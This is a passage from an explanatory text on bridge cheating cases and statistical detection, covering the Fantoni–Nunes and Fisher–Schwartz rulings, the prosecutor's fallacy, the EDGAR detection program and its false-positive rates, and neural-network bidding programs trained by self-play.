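Other experts for the players disputed how the cards had been classified. Some cards lay at a slant, some moved during the trick, and a camera distorts angles. The League's investigators had originally left out ambiguous cards. The defence pointed out that if 322 of the 323 cards were ambiguous and the last one fitted the code, this method would give the code a perfect score. Nicolas Hammond's 112 leads included slanted cards, but Canela objected to that too, because a player may not have meant a diagonal card as either signal.

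Carlo Colombo, another defence expert, wrote a computer program to measure the angles. The League accepted his measurements and told the panel that he and Nicolas Hammond disagreed about only one card. The angles were as follows, with 0° for horizontal and 90° for vertical.

| Angle | Cards |
|---|---|
| 0–10° | 45 |
| 10–20° | 12 |
| 20–30° | 7 |
| 30–40° | 3 |
| 40–50° | 0 |
| 50–60° | 3 |
| 60–70° | 2 |
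| 70–80° | 12 |
| 80–90° | 29 |

Most cards lay close to one of the two positions, and none was within five degrees of a true diagonal, so biased reading of the videos is unlikely to have produced the pattern. The players' experts said that proper measurement would reduce the code's accuracy from 90.64% to 83.9%, which is still far better than chance.

A much harsher test counts as failures all 15 cards between 20° and 70°, along with the eight leads that pointed the wrong way. At least 89 of the 112 leads still fit. If each lead has Lawler's 60% chance of fitting by luck, 89 or more would fit about once in 100,000 attempts. That is strong evidence for a rule chosen in advance, but it would be too weak if we allowed for a million other possible codes. The fresh data therefore matter much more than the enormous number from the urn calculation.

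The defence also thought it suspicious that the League had abandoned the singleton rule partway through. Six of the seven singleton leads had fitted Woolsey's version, and Nicolas Hammond considered seven too few to prove anything. Dropping the rule made the urn result less impressive, because it turned successes into failures. The decision to study only opening leads is harder for the League to defend, because the later cards had fitted the code less well. The League said it had wanted to limit the work of its experts, who were unpaid volunteers. That may be true, but the final figures don't show how well the code fitted the cards left out.

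### The transposed conditional

Marjolaine Viret, also for the players, accused the League's experts of the prosecutor's fallacy, which statisticians call the transposed conditional. They had calculated the probability of the evidence if the players were innocent, then written as though this were the probability that the players were innocent given the evidence.

These can be very different. In the earlier base-rate example, the test flagged only 5% of innocent pairs, but about 85% of the pairs it flagged were innocent.

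Bayes' theorem gives the correct relation. If *E* is the evidence, *I* is innocence and *G* is guilt, then

P(*I* | *E*) ÷ P(*G* | *E*) = [P(*E* | *I*) ÷ P(*E* | *G*)] × [P(*I*) ÷ P(*G*)].

The last bracket contains the odds of innocence before anyone looked at the evidence. Those odds would hardly matter if innocence meant only random placement. Even if just one pair in a million used such a code, the leads would reduce the chance of random placement to far below one in a billion.

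But innocence also includes the possibility that someone misread the videos or that both players had an innocent habit. If there was one chance in a thousand that one of these had produced the table, P(*E* | *I*) is roughly one in a thousand, however small the probability under random placement. Viret's objection means that the League had to address these explanations with other evidence, such as Colombo's measurements and the fresh matches, though it doesn't make random placement plausible.

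Viret added that only the panel, which had all the evidence, could decide whether the League had proved its case. Lawler and Nicolas Hammond had both gone further and declared their conclusions proven beyond any reasonable doubt.

### Why the appeal succeeded

Three arbitrators heard the appeal in Lausanne in April 2017. The outcome depended on the word "prearranged" in the version of Law 73 then in force. The panel found that the offence had two elements, arranging a method of exchanging information and using it. A majority regarded the arrangement as the main element, and the League had accused the pair of using one particular code throughout the championship. The League therefore had to prove that this code existed.

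It had to do so to the panel's "comfortable satisfaction", a standard that the Court of Arbitration for Sport uses in disciplinary cases. This standard is stricter than the balance of probability (more likely than not) but less strict than proof beyond reasonable doubt, and more serious charges require more certainty. Because the charge and the penalties were serious, the panel wanted a high level of certainty.

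The majority thought the alleged code had too many contradictions. Slanted cards would confuse the partner, and the eight leads that pointed the wrong way would mislead them. The code also seemed to clash with Slavinsky, the pair's legal system of leads, because only Slavinsky treated the jack as an honour.

The bridge evidence also went badly for the League. Its expert, Bas Drijver, called the code the best ever but had reviewed only eight to ten hands. Carlos Fernández Sanchiz, for the players, had reviewed more than 50. He thought the code could not be applied in 21 of them, and that in five the pair made defensive plays that even an average player with the code's supposed information would have avoided. Drijver could only guess at the reasons.

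Lawler and Peter Buchen, another of the League's experts, had also conceded that they might know only part of the code. The majority concluded that a partial code might be no code at all, or a completely different one, and would not punish the players on that basis. It also rejected the calculations, because they depended on a partial hypothesis and on how the experts had selected and classified the cards.

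As a fallback, the League argued that nobody can prove secret signalling directly without a confession, so the players should have to explain why their cards were not placed at random. The majority replied that the League hadn't proved that the placement was non-random.

The arbitration panel set aside the ban in January 2018. It wrote that this "does not mean that the Players are innocent of any wrongdoing", only that the League had failed to prove an infraction to the majority's satisfaction, and that a future investigation with better data might end differently. Nor did the panel find that the players had cheated. The European Bridge League's *CAS Judgement released on Fantoni-Nunes appeal* (2018) also gives the orders on costs, which required the League to pay 80% of the cost of the arbitration and 2,000 Swiss francs to the players.

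### Was the majority right?

A Spectator columnist's complaint that the court had no bridge players on it is weak. The court heard a bridge expert from each side, and it had good reason to prefer the one who had studied more hands. The League had chosen to argue that the code was immensely valuable, but its witness could not explain the hands on which the players seemed to ignore it.

The majority also had reason to insist on a definite accusation. An accuser who may revise the code whenever a card doesn't fit can eventually convict anybody, and the League's case had changed from 323 defensive cards with two meanings to 112 leads with one. To explain the leads that didn't fit, the League suggested, much as the Disciplinary Committee had, that the players had departed from the code to avoid detection. They may have, but the explanation was poor because if leads that fit are evidence of a code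 and leads that don't are evidence of concealment, no set of leads could clear the players.

But the majority set too high a standard when it treated errors and slanted cards as signs that no code existed. By Nicolas Hammond's figures, a partner who ignored the card's angle would expect an unseen honour on 40% of leads. A partner who read the angle would expect one on 89% of vertical leads and 5% of horizontal leads. This partner would sometimes be wrong, but much less often than an honest player who had to guess. Defenders' everyday legal signals are also sometimes ambiguous.

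A signal does not have to help on every deal, either. The leader's partner can often work out what to do from the auction or the dummy, which explains many of the hands on which the code had no use. The five hands that Fernández Sanchiz identified are better evidence for the players. But experts sometimes defend strangely without any code, and we can't judge how much weight five such hands deserve without knowing how often this happens. The objection about the jack is weak, because a player can use two signals that define an honour differently as long as the partner knows both.

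The weakest part of the award is its treatment of the fresh data. The majority said that the Bermuda Bowl videos were of poor quality and that nobody had measured the angles. This is a reasonable ground for ignoring those 20 leads, but it has little bearing on the 59 leads from Opatija, where Colombo had measured the cards for the defence and the honour rule had not failed once. The majority wanted calculations that included every slanted card, but it did not estimate how much difference this would make.

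It was also a mistake to doubt that the signal existed because it had been only partly decoded. An observer who has worked out the meaning of only one of four signals still knows what that one means. If a rule keeps predicting correctly on new deals, a gap elsewhere in the code does not make its successes more likely to be luck. The statistics alone seem to favor the League's claim that the angle carried information, though the League had not shown how the players came to use it.

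That last point is a problem for any rule that requires proof of prearrangement, because people or AI agents who have only an implicit understanding have made no agreement for an investigator to find. Law 73 separately prohibited communication through the manner of play, without mentioning any arrangement, but the League had based its case on the code. The 2024 changes to Laws 73 and 89 partly solved this problem for bridge.

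### What later happened to the pair

An Italian tribunal had already convicted the players on much the same theory in March 2016. According to the Neapolitan Club's *Fantunes FIGB Sentence*, a summary on a bridge news site, the angle of the card matched the hand on 121 of 127 leads. The Italian tribunal counted singletons as well as honours and included matches from the Bermuda Bowl. It held that the signal was illegal even if the players gained nothing from it, and banned each of them for three years. In June, the English Bridge Union (2016) reported that an Italian appeal court had upheld the ban.

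The European award did not immediately end the case. In a letter that the Neapolitan Club reproduced in March 2018, the WBF told the Spanish federation that the Italian ban concerned different rules and different hands, and that member federations still had to enforce it. In July the Italian federal appeal tribunal lifted the ban "for lack of evidence". The Neapolitan Club reported the tribunal's reasoning as being that a defendant who is convicted and then acquitted is innocent. The arbitrators in Lausanne had been careful not to declare the players innocent. The players promised not to play together again, and said that this was not an admission of guilt.

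The League did not challenge the award, a decision its president announced in a message that the Neapolitan Club published. The League had cited the pair's July 2016 expulsion from the American Contract Bridge League, which neither ruling changed, as support for the card code. But the Court of Arbitration for Sport noted that the American case involved a different, more complicated code, which combined noises with the spacing of the bidding cards. A conviction for using another code may make an accusation more believable, but it doesn't establish what the angle of a card meant.

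In August 2021 Italy included Fantoni in its team for a European qualifying event. The Neapolitan Club's *Open letter to the WBF, EBL, European NBOs* shows that the other countries' players agreed Italy could legally field him but found his inclusion unacceptable. They forfeited their matches against Italy, so the Italians won without playing.

The European Bridge League's *Eligibility & Disciplinary Matters* (2022) sets out the policy that the organisers adopted afterwards. National federations agreed not to nominate players convicted of collusive cheating for some time after their bans had ended, and players could no longer choose their opponents. The policy fits Fantoni's case awkwardly, because by then both of the European convictions no longer stood. The boycott had imposed a penalty that the official bodies could not impose, and it had done so without a hearing or a standard of proof.

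### A signal that led to a lasting ban

The same championship in Opatija led to a case against the Israeli pair Lotan Fisher and Ron Schwartz, who allegedly signaled through the position of the board. *Professional bridge has a cheating problem* quotes an account of how the signal worked.

If the defender wanted a spade lead, the defender placed the board in the middle and all the way across to the other side. Each of the other suits had its own position, and there was another for no preference.

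This account includes a comparison that the Fantoni–Nunes evidence lacked. When Fisher and Schwartz were declarer and dummy, and so had no lead to suggest to each other, they cleared away the tray and board in the usual way. They were inconsistent only when defending. An innocent habit would probably have appeared in both situations. Nobody had established how Fantoni and Nunes placed their cards when they had nothing to signal, and their defence complained about this.

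A critique published by the Neapolitan Club raised some familiar objections, arguing that 22 boards were too few for statistical conclusions and that the accusers had adjusted the spade signal along the way. The European Bridge League's *EBL Disciplinary Commission 19.05.2016* (2016) nevertheless announced bans of five years for each member of the pair and life for the partnership, the same bans that Fantoni and Nunes would receive two months later. In August 2016 an Israeli ethics committee also found the pair guilty, and *Statement by Mr Gilad Ofir* (Ofir, 2016) announced that the Israeli federation would give up two European titles that its teams had won with them.

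The Israeli ban was for life, with possible reinstatement after ten years. Letters in the Neapolitan Club's *EBL* show that it was still keeping Fisher out of European events in February 2022, after his European ban had expired. In his letter, Fisher apologised for the damage and pointed out that he had never appealed against the European decision. The Court of Arbitration for Sport therefore never had to decide whether the evidence about the board met the standard that the evidence about the cards had not met.

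## EDGAR: detecting cheating pairs from their results

The investigators who studied the Opatija championship had video of the cards and the board. Online, two partners can read their hands to each other over the telephone, and the website records only their bids and plays. Investigators have no gestures to decode, so they look for the effect of the illicit information on the players' decisions. In *Cheating at Professional Bridge* (2016), the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that if a pair keeps making plays that should fail given what the players are supposed to know, and those plays keep working, the partners are signalling somehow.

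An accuser who relies on a pair's results doesn't have to specify a code, the step at which the case against Fantoni and Nunes failed. But the accuser has to tell cheats apart from skilful or lucky players, who also get good results.

### Actions that only the partner's cards explain

The computer scientist Jeff Yan, in *Collusion Detection in Online Bridge* (2010), proposed a way to automate the search. For a given bid or opening lead, a bridge program lists the actions that a player could justify from their own cards and the auction. Call this set *H*, for honest. The program then looks at the partner's cards too, and lists the actions that would suit someone who knew both hands. Call this set *C*, for collusive. It flags the player's actual choice, *a*, if

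*a* ∈ *C* and *a* ∉ *H*.

Regret audits of AI agents make a similar comparison. Yan's example comes from a real online game.

| | Spades | Hearts | Diamonds | Clubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | A K J 6 4 3 | 9 2 | 7 5 | K Q 3 |
| South | Q 5 2 | 8 6 4 | A J 10 8 6 | 5 4 |

South passed, West opened one heart, North doubled and East raised to two hearts. A double this early in the auction normally asks partner to choose a suit. South's best suit is clearly diamonds, and since two diamonds no longer outranks the last bid, the only bid the program puts in *H* is three diamonds. South bid two spades with only three cards in the suit, and everyone passed. That contract is excellent, because North and South hold nine spades between them, including the top four. When it can see both hands, the program puts two spades in *C*, so it flags the bid.

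North's double was a poor choice with such long spades, but an honest South had no way to know that.

The result depends heavily on what goes into *H*. South no longer had to bid after East did, so an honest South might have passed. A timid one might even have bid two spades, to stay a level lower and hope that North had four spades. The program would have flagged nothing if it had allowed for that.

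Yan also gives a test for penalty doubles, which a player makes in the belief that the opponents will fail. Against a contract at level *n*, the declarer needs *n* + 6 of the 13 tricks, so the defenders need 8 − *n* to defeat it. Let *t* be the number of defensive tricks that the doubler can expect, given their own hand and the auction, and *T* the number that someone who saw both defenders' hands would expect. The double is suspicious if *t* < 8 − *n* ≤ *T*. For example, a double of four hearts by a player with two likely tricks is suspicious if their partner turns out to have two more that nobody could have inferred from the bidding.

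A single deal is not enough to convict anyone. A suspicious action may be a lucky gamble, a misclick or, as Yan acknowledged, a genius's imaginative play. A beginner's honest choices differ from an expert's, so *H* ought to depend on the player's skill. Yan also expected strong players who cheat to learn what would arouse suspicion and what they could explain away.

### Too many right guesses

Nicolas Hammond, who made the urn calculation for the European Bridge League, later wrote a book on detecting cheating. According to a summary by the forum contributor hrothgar (2019, *Detecting Cheating at Bridge*), Hammond argues that breaking codes does not work against pairs who keep changing them, so he checks whether players succeed too often at decisions that should be guesses.

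Suppose a defender has to switch to one of two suits. The defender's cards are the same in both suits, and so are the dummy's. An honest defender will choose correctly about half the time. If a pair gets 12 out of 20 such guesses right, that is little evidence of cheating, because luck alone would do at least as well about one time in four. At the same 60% success rate, luck would produce a result at least as good as 120 out of 200 about once in 350 attempts, and 300 out of 500 about once in 200,000.

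Another contributor to the thread worried that the method amounted to a ban on defending better than Lauria and Versace, a famous Italian pair. That would be a serious objection to a test that simply counted good results, but it is weaker against one limited to real guesses, where skill shouldn't help. Someone still has to decide which decisions are real guesses. hrothgar found the book's algorithms "really opaque" and thought its methods could not justify prosecuting anyone.

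He did suggest a way to improve the evidence. Tournament organisers know the deals in advance, so an analyst could pick out the revealing ones and predict, before play, which pairs would guess unusually well on them. The players' experts in the Fantoni–Nunes case could hardly have objected that such a prediction was fitted to the results after the fact.

In *Cheating Detection*, a guest editorial for *The Bridge World* in September 2021, the economist Richard Zeckhauser suggested comparing a pair's bidding and defense with its own declarer play. A declarer can see the partner's cards on the table, so private messages are of little use. A pair that bids and defends like champions but plays as declarer like average club members is therefore suspicious. This comparison addresses much of the worry about Lauria and Versace, since brilliant honest defenders are usually good declarers too.

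### How EDGAR scores a player

The American Contract Bridge League (ACBL), which organises tournament bridge in much of North America, began using a program called EDGAR in February 2024. Brian Platnick and Franco Baseggio developed it for a non-profit body. The name stands for "Everyone Deserves a Game Above Reproach". The EDGAR Association's *About EDGAR* (2023) says it also honours Edgar Kaplan, the "father of modern bridge ethics". The program examines complete records of online deals, using rules that a bridge player can follow. The EDGAR Association's *What Does EDGAR Actually Do?* says that it contains no artificial intelligence or "black box models".

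EDGAR consists of many detectors, each of which collects similar decisions and classes them as hits, misses or sometimes neutral (EDGAR Association, 2023). One detector, from Kit Woolsey, looks at opening leads from a king without a neighbouring honour against a trump contract. Such a lead is risky, but it works well if the partner has the ace or queen. An honest player will find one there only some of the time, so a player whose partner almost always has one probably knew about it.

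The main detector for opening leads is Kit-O-Matic. The EDGAR Association's *Opening Lead Advice for Beginners & EDGAR's Kit-O-Matic* introduces it through a story about a much simpler program, LeBot, which chooses a lead from the leader's own hand and the auction. It then scores its choice and the human's by how well each fits the partner's cards, and the better lead wins. LeBot wins 48% of the decided contests against novices and 42% against experts. Results vary widely for players with few deals, but against novices with more than 5,000 deals, LeBot wins between 40% and 57%. "LeCrusher", a club player with over 7,000 deals who is on the ACBL's list of disciplined players, makes leads that look almost random but loses to LeBot only 11% of the time.

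LeBot is a stand-in for an honest player, much like the set *H* in Yan's method. Kit-O-Matic has better rules and gives more weight to leads that could gain or lose a lot. It scores a lead by the partner's cards because the number of tricks actually taken can be misleading. A wild lead may lose no tricks on a particular deal, or the only lead that defeats the contract may be one that no sensible player would find.

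This detector flags a player, even a novice, only if they beat experts by a wide margin over many leads. This protects improving players, but it also misses a weak player whose partner's hints raise them only to the level of a decent expert.

### Weird leads

The "weird leads" detector shows how EDGAR can allow for differences in skill. It covers leads that experienced players hardly ever make, such as a low card from ace-queen-small-small or king-queen-jack-small against a trump contract. A lead counts as a hit if the partner has an honour next in rank to one of the leader's, and as a miss otherwise.

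ACBL District 11's *Computer Based Cheating Detection* (2025), a guide for the district's members, reproduces the developers' figures from millions of hands. The weakest players make a weird lead about once in 40 times and the strongest about once in 1,700, but the miss rate is around 52% whatever the player's ability. That makes sense, because a player who leads from one of these holdings without knowing the partner's cards is relying on how the cards happen to lie, which skill can't change.

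So EDGAR doesn't need to know how good a player is to judge this particular kind of luck. Suppose a weak player makes 1,000 opening leads, which takes roughly 4,000 deals. About 25 will be weird, and an innocent player should hit on about 12 of them. The chance of 20 or more hits is

Σ C(25, *k*) × 0.48ᵏ × 0.52²⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 20 to 25,

or about 1 in 930. That sounds damning until one remembers how many people the league has to check. Among 38,000 innocent players with the same record of leads, about 41 would do this well by luck.

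### Adding up weak evidence

EDGAR therefore combines many detectors over hundreds or thousands of deals. The EDGAR Association has not set out all of EDGAR's weights, but a simple model shows why combining evidence works. If honest players get a certain type of decision right with probability *h* and cheats with probability *c*, each right decision multiplies the odds that the player is a cheat by *c* ÷ *h*, and each wrong one multiplies them by (1 − *c*) ÷ (1 − *h*).

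Let *h* be 0.5 and *c* be 0.6. A hit then multiplies the odds by 1.2 and a miss by 0.8, so no single deal changes the odds much. But 300 hits and 200 misses multiply them by 1.2³⁰⁰ × 0.8²⁰⁰, which is about 24,000. The misses are as important as the hits, because they clear an honest player who makes strange plays. The model also assumes that the decisions are independent, and they may not be if they all reflect the same unusual style.

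The EDGAR Association first tests a new detector on a small group of "known" cheats, typically from the league's disciplinary list, and an equal number of "known" innocent pairs. The detector has to separate the two groups easily. The developers then review a large sample of its ratings deal by deal to check that it isn't mistaking an innocent style, expert play or novice play for cheating. Finally, they run it on thousands of pairs. During EDGAR's initial development, human investigators confirmed every pair it flagged at this final stage.

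This is careful work, but the detectors could all miss kinds of cheating that nobody has caught, because the known cheats are the ones somebody had already caught and the developers now check new detectors partly against old ones. One contributor to hrothgar's thread had foreseen this weakness in programs trained on other players' beliefs about who cheats. An investigator who confirms a flag by looking at the same deals may repeat the program's mistake. A better test would be the experiment Yan proposed, in which researchers ask some pairs to cheat and others to play honestly, without telling the analysts which are which.

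EDGAR sorts players into green, yellow and red, and an analyst reviews each red report before it goes to the league. According to the EDGAR Association, the program compares how consistent the results are with normal play and with collusion. It doesn't give a probability that anyone cheated, and it leaves the verdict to the organisation that uses it. But the league's regional director Larry Sealy (2024), in *EDGAR Update*, defined red as "Cheating beyond a Reasonable Doubt". Unless the league has also allowed for how rare cheating is, this definition makes the transposed conditional error again. Six months later the league told members that EDGAR was "simply a tool for flagging suspicious activity" (ACBL, 2024), which is closer to what its developers describe.

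### How many flagged players are innocent?

If 3% of 38,000 players cheat and EDGAR catches 60% of them, it flags 684 of the 1,140 cheats and misses 456. The number of innocent players it flags depends on the false-positive rate. The table also shows the results if only 1% cheat.

| Players who cheat | False-positive rate | Cheats flagged | Innocent players flagged | Share of flagged players who cheated |
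|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.1% | 684 | 37 | 95% |
| 3% | 1% | 684 | 369 | 65% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 228 | 38 | 86% |
| 1% | 1% | 228 | 376 | 38% |

Even a 1% false-positive rate would make a red report poor grounds for a suspension, so the developers would rather miss some cheats than flag honest pairs. In support of the program, the EDGAR Association (2023) quotes an outside expert who expects it to let some guilty players through but adds that "if EDGAR says a pair cheated, that pair cheated".

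The league's results give some idea of whether that confidence is justified. ACBL District 11 reports that by March 2025 EDGAR had scanned almost 38,000 members and the league had accused about 3.25% of them, with 784 convictions. That percentage looks too high, because it would mean more than 1,200 accusations, whereas the ACBL's *July CDR Changes and CBCD Update Summary* (2025) counts 1,007 red results among 37,875 players examined, or 2.66%. The ACBL (2025) said it had charged or warned about 900 players. The league had asked for checks on only about 12,000 of the 37,875 and examined the rest because they were those players' partners.

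By 30 June 2026 the league had finished checking everyone who played online between 2020 and February 2024. Sealy (2026), in *CBCD Update*, reports 80,521 players, 2,097 reds (2.60%) and 2,012 people the league had charged or warned.

The 2.60% figure is not the share of players who cheat, because it includes any false positives and excludes the cheats EDGAR missed. It also combines groups with very different base rates. Up to August 2025, the league often checked players because somebody had complained about them, and 5.37% of the players it checked got a red result. In the following six months, when it chose players mostly at random, the figure was 1.13%. The complainants evidently noticed something, although they and EDGAR may sometimes have reacted to the same unusual but honest play.

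Those later checks also limit how high the false-positive rate can be. EDGAR flagged 444 of the 39,253 players the league asked about. If it flagged 1% of innocent players, about 390 of the 444 would be innocent. At 0.1%, about 39 would be. We can't tell from these totals which rate is closer to the truth, but an earlier result favours the lower one. *EDGAR Results Update* (Sealy, 2024) shows that the first two runs were mostly of ACBL employees. Those runs flagged two of 1,392 employees, officials and partners. A 1% false-positive rate would have produced about 14 flags even if none of them had cheated. Some of these people may have played too few deals online for EDGAR to flag them, so this is only modest evidence for the lower rate.

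### What the arbitrators see

Players who dispute a charge can go to the Institute for Bridge Arbitration, whose panels of expert players replace the league's own hearings. Reports conflict on whether anyone has been acquitted there. Mark Friedlander, writing for the institute in December 2024, said that no charged party had yet been acquitted. ACBL District 11, which reproduces his article, says on the same page that one of 12 completed arbitrations had ended in "a reversal or acquittal". Ray Yuenger, an ACBL member who examined 15 awards in March 2025, found reduced punishments but no acquittals. The case District 11 counted may have been one of these reductions.

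Arbitrators have since cleared some players. Sealy (2025), in *CBCD Update*, reported in November that arbitrators had resolved five cases since the summer and found the accused "Not Responsible" in one. In July 2026 Sealy reported four more decisions since February, one of which cleared two players. Of the 2,012 people the league had charged or warned, it lists only 52 under arbitration. People who fight a charge aren't a random sample, so their success rate is a poor measure of EDGAR's accuracy.

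It's also a poor measure because the arbitrators weren't judging EDGAR. Friedlander explained that the league's evidence consisted of hand analysis by the Recorder, the official who investigates complaints. After EDGAR identified a suspect, the Recorder went through the deals and collected dozens that pointed to cheating. But the letters notifying players of the charges cited EDGAR's statistics, so many of the accused focused their defence on attacking the program, even though it wasn't part of the case against them.

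Hand analysis lets expert arbitrators consider whether a player misread the auction or pressed the wrong button. The accused can also answer a claim about a particular bid more easily than they can answer a score. Friedlander said that the players' explanations, which included luck, misclicks and superior bidding systems, did not hold up when the hands were examined in detail.

But selecting deals can make an innocent pair look guilty. Suppose the pair makes an odd play that succeeds by luck on one deal in a hundred. After 5,000 deals, the Recorder could fill a dossier with 50 of them. To judge the dossier, the arbitrators need to know how often the pair made similar plays that failed, which EDGAR's detectors count. The EDGAR Association regards the total evidence from many deals as far more reliable than a few "smoking guns". If so, arbitrators have been receiving the weaker part of the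 evidence. It would be better to give them both the selected deals and the totals, including the plays that failed, and to let the accused pair's own expert check the program.

When the ACBL introduced EDGAR, it promised access to the algorithm for statisticians, programmers and anyone else who wanted to "look under the hood". Zeckhauser had argued that a detection system should be secret so that cheats couldn't evade it. A league could address both concerns by publishing the rules and keeping its choice of thresholds and deals private. But anyone facing suspension based on a score should be able to have an expert examine how the program produced it.

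### Penalties and the pressure to settle

Most of the accused never reach an arbitrator. Of the 2,012 people in Sealy's table, 665 received warnings and 1,133 went through fast-track discipline. In fast-track cases, the league sets a standard penalty that applies unless the player chooses arbitration within 30 days. The league had expelled eight people, and 41 had resigned with charges pending.

The penalty depends mainly on a player's masterpoints, the league's running total of tournament success. According to ACBL District 11, a player with at most 500 masterpoints can receive an official warning if they have a clean record and cheated with only one partner. They must also complete an ethics course and pledge. More experienced players face suspension. In May 2024, according to Sealy, the league lengthened suspensions by 50% for people who cheated with several partners. Fast-track discipline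 at first covered players with fewer than 2,500 masterpoints (88% of members), and since November 2024 it has covered almost everyone.

A warning counts as a first strike, and a second strike means expulsion. This is harsher on wrongly accused players than it looks because, as with two amber psyches, the two mistakes may not be independent. If a player's unusual style caused the first false positive, it may well cause another.

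In July 2025 the league softened the penalties, effective that August. Suspended players may now ask a club manager to admit them to certain club games, where they can't earn masterpoints or play with the partner they cheated with. People who cheated only in 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic had moved much of the game online, receive a warning if they had fewer than 5,000 masterpoints and a 60-day suspension if they had more. Sealy notes that this concession requires "clear and convincing evidence" that they stopped before 2022. It excludes several groups, including people with earlier ethical violations or several complicit partners. The league applied the concession retroactively to fast-track cases.

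In *Is the ACBL Trying to Discourage Arbitration of Cheating Charges* (October 2024), Yuenger complained that the shock of a charge, the cost of a hearing and the threat of a heavier penalty all push people to settle. Friedlander replied in effect that the $900 filing fee had not been a problem, since only one party had claimed to be unable to afford it, and the institute had reduced it substantially. But that count leaves out anyone who saw the fee and decided not to file.

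Even someone who can easily afford $900 may do better to settle. Suppose an innocent player expects a panel to get the case wrong half the time, and losing doubles the suspension. The average suspension is then the same either way, and settling saves the fee and the trouble. An uncontested penalty is therefore weak evidence of guilt. The league did remove one source of pressure in 2025, when it stopped requiring an admission of guilt in its ethics certificate. But it also plans to rely more on settlements. In its summer report (ACBL, 2026), the board notes a significant decline in contested hearings across its disciplinary system and proposes extending fast-track discipline to other violations.

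Friedlander raised a different complaint about fairness. Some of the guilty are experienced pairs who set out to win masterpoints by cheating, while others are confused, often elderly players who hardly think of online bridge as real. The rules required the same scale of penalties for both, and arbitrators could not take the difference into account. A test based on results can't tell them apart either, because a telephone call to a partner improves the opening leads in the same way whether or not the caller thinks of it as cheating.

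### When cheating stops paying

The earlier calculation for a director's penalties assumed that a pair loses its gain on each deal where the director catches it. But an online cheat may have years of good results before EDGAR examines them, and the victims can't replay those games. Let *g* be the value of everything the cheat gains in that time, *F* the loss from the penalty, *p* the chance that the league punishes a cheat and *f* the chance that it punishes an honest player.

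On average, a cheat gets *g* − *pF* and an honest player gets −*fF*. Honesty pays better if

(*p* − *f*)*F* > *g*, or *F* > *g* ÷ (*p* − *f*).

If *p* is 60% and *f* is 0.1%, the penalty must be about 1.7 times the gain from cheating. If the league relies on tips and catches only 5% of cheats, the penalty must be more than 20 times the gain. In 2021 Zeckhauser complained that ordinary cheats knew nobody was likely to be watching them, and he compared the remedy to the scoring system that American tax authorities use to pick returns for audit. Inexpensive screening makes moderate penalties workable. False positives increase the penalty needed, because a player who expects to be punished anyway has less reason to stay honest.

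The chance of detection also depends on how often a pair cheats. In the model with hit rates of 50% and 60%, 12 right guesses out of 20 multiply the odds of guilt by only 1.5. EDGAR is very unlikely to catch a pair that exchanges information just a few times a year. Such a pair gains very little over a season of club games, but a single well-chosen message could decide a championship, where *g* is largest. As hrothgar pointed out, pairs who choose cleverly which deals to cheat on would be almost impossible to convict on statistics. Championships therefore still need screens and other physical restrictions.

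EDGAR can also miss undisclosed understandings between partners, which Law 40 was written to expose. The program records players' explanations of their bids but does not interpret them, because people give them inconsistently, and Kit-O-Matic leaves out confusing auctions. A pair with an undisclosed bidding understanding may get better results than their opponents can explain. EDGAR might detect those results, but it couldn't show whether the pair had used a telephone, a hidden code or a habit that neither had ever mentioned.

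The league doesn't yet know how much EDGAR has deterred cheating, because its first full review covered people who were already playing online when it began. It now plans to check newer players and recheck those who have served suspensions. It has already found some relapses. In spring 2026 the ACBL (2026) reported that it had suspended two repeat offenders pending a hearing and that both had resigned.

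## Bridge programs that learn their own bidding

Two bridge partners can recall past deals and describe a habit to their opponents even if they have never discussed it, but a program that learned to bid by playing against itself can't. Its bidding system is a large set of numbers in a neural network, and its developers may know no more than its opponents about which hands it opens with two diamonds.

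Developers can give a bidding program a million hands and record what it bids, a test that no director can run on a human pair. A partnership with learned bidding can meet the duty to disclose only if the developers can extract a good enough description from those records and the opponents can use it.

### Bidding systems that nobody wrote

Traditional bridge programs bid by rules that programmers took from human players. The best known is WBridge5, by Yves Costel, which won the World Computer-Bridge Championship six times between 2005 and 2018 and became the standard opponent for researchers' programs. Learning programs improve through self-play. Copies of a program play with and against each other, and training makes the calls that led to good scores more likely.

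*Competitive Bridge Bidding with Deep Neural Networks* (Rong, Qin and An, 2019) divides bidding between two networks. The estimation network takes a player's own cards and the auction so far, and gives the chance that the partner holds each card in the pack. The policy network uses these 52 probabilities, along with the same cards and auction, to choose one of the 38 possible calls. The estimation network learns to approximate the probabilities that Bayes' theorem would give exactly. For the exact calculation, a player who sees 13 cards would have to consider about 8 billion possible hands for the partner, and the calculation would grow with every call because the partner's calls also depended on the partner's own estimates.

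Rong and colleagues first trained both networks on about a million deals from expert tournaments, then through self-play on two million random deals. The final system beat the version that had only imitated experts by about 2.3 IMPs a deal. To gain that much, it must have started making some bids with different hands, and nobody had chosen or recorded those changes. The researchers described "translating" the system into a convention for human partners as future work.

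Self-play can also start with no human examples, but then a pair easily gets stuck with a poor code, because neither partner gains by changing it alone. Tian, Gong and Jiang (2020), in *Joint Policy Search for Multi-agent Collaboration with Imperfect Information*, dealt with this by changing both partners' behaviour together. They proved that the resulting change in the average score is

Σ π′(*h*) × [*v*(*h*, new action) − *v*(*h*)].

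The sum runs over every situation *h* (a complete deal and the auction so far) in which a player's behaviour changes. π′(*h*) is the chance of reaching *h* under the new behaviour, and *v* is the average score if everyone follows the old behaviour from then on.

For example, suppose North starts to make a bid it has never used, to show a type of strong hand that comes up on one deal in ten. If South responds as before, the pair loses 2 IMPs each time. If South also changes its response, the pair gains back 5 IMPs, so the two changes together are worth 0.1 × (−2) + 0.1 × 5 = 0.3 IMPs a deal. A method that changes one player at a time adopts neither change, because North's alone loses 0.2 IMPs a deal and South's alone has no effect if North never makes the bid.

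Tian and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a small game where one player sends yes-or-no signals and the other guesses a number. With three signals and eight numbers, players trained by ordinary self-play guessed correctly 60% of the time on average. With seven signals and 128 numbers, they were correct only 2% of the time, although a perfect code exists. Joint policy search improved another method's solutions to the larger game from an average of 85% to 100%. In bridge, the researchers had to use an approximate version without the mathematical guarantee, and they ran the search in only a small share of training games.

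Kita, Koyamada and colleagues (2024) got a better result with existing methods in *A Simple, Solid, and Reproducible Baseline for Bridge Bidding AI*. They trained a network to imitate WBridge5 playing Standard American Yellow Card, a simple human system popular online. They then improved the network through self-play against randomly chosen earlier versions, and released the code and models.

| System | Where training started | IMPs per deal against WBridge5 (± standard error) | Deals |
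|---|---|---|---|
| Rong and colleagues | Expert tournament records | +0.25 | 64 |
| Tian and colleagues | No examples | +0.63 ± 0.22 | 1,000 |
| Lockhart and colleagues | WBridge5's bidding | +0.85 ± 0.05 | 10,000 |
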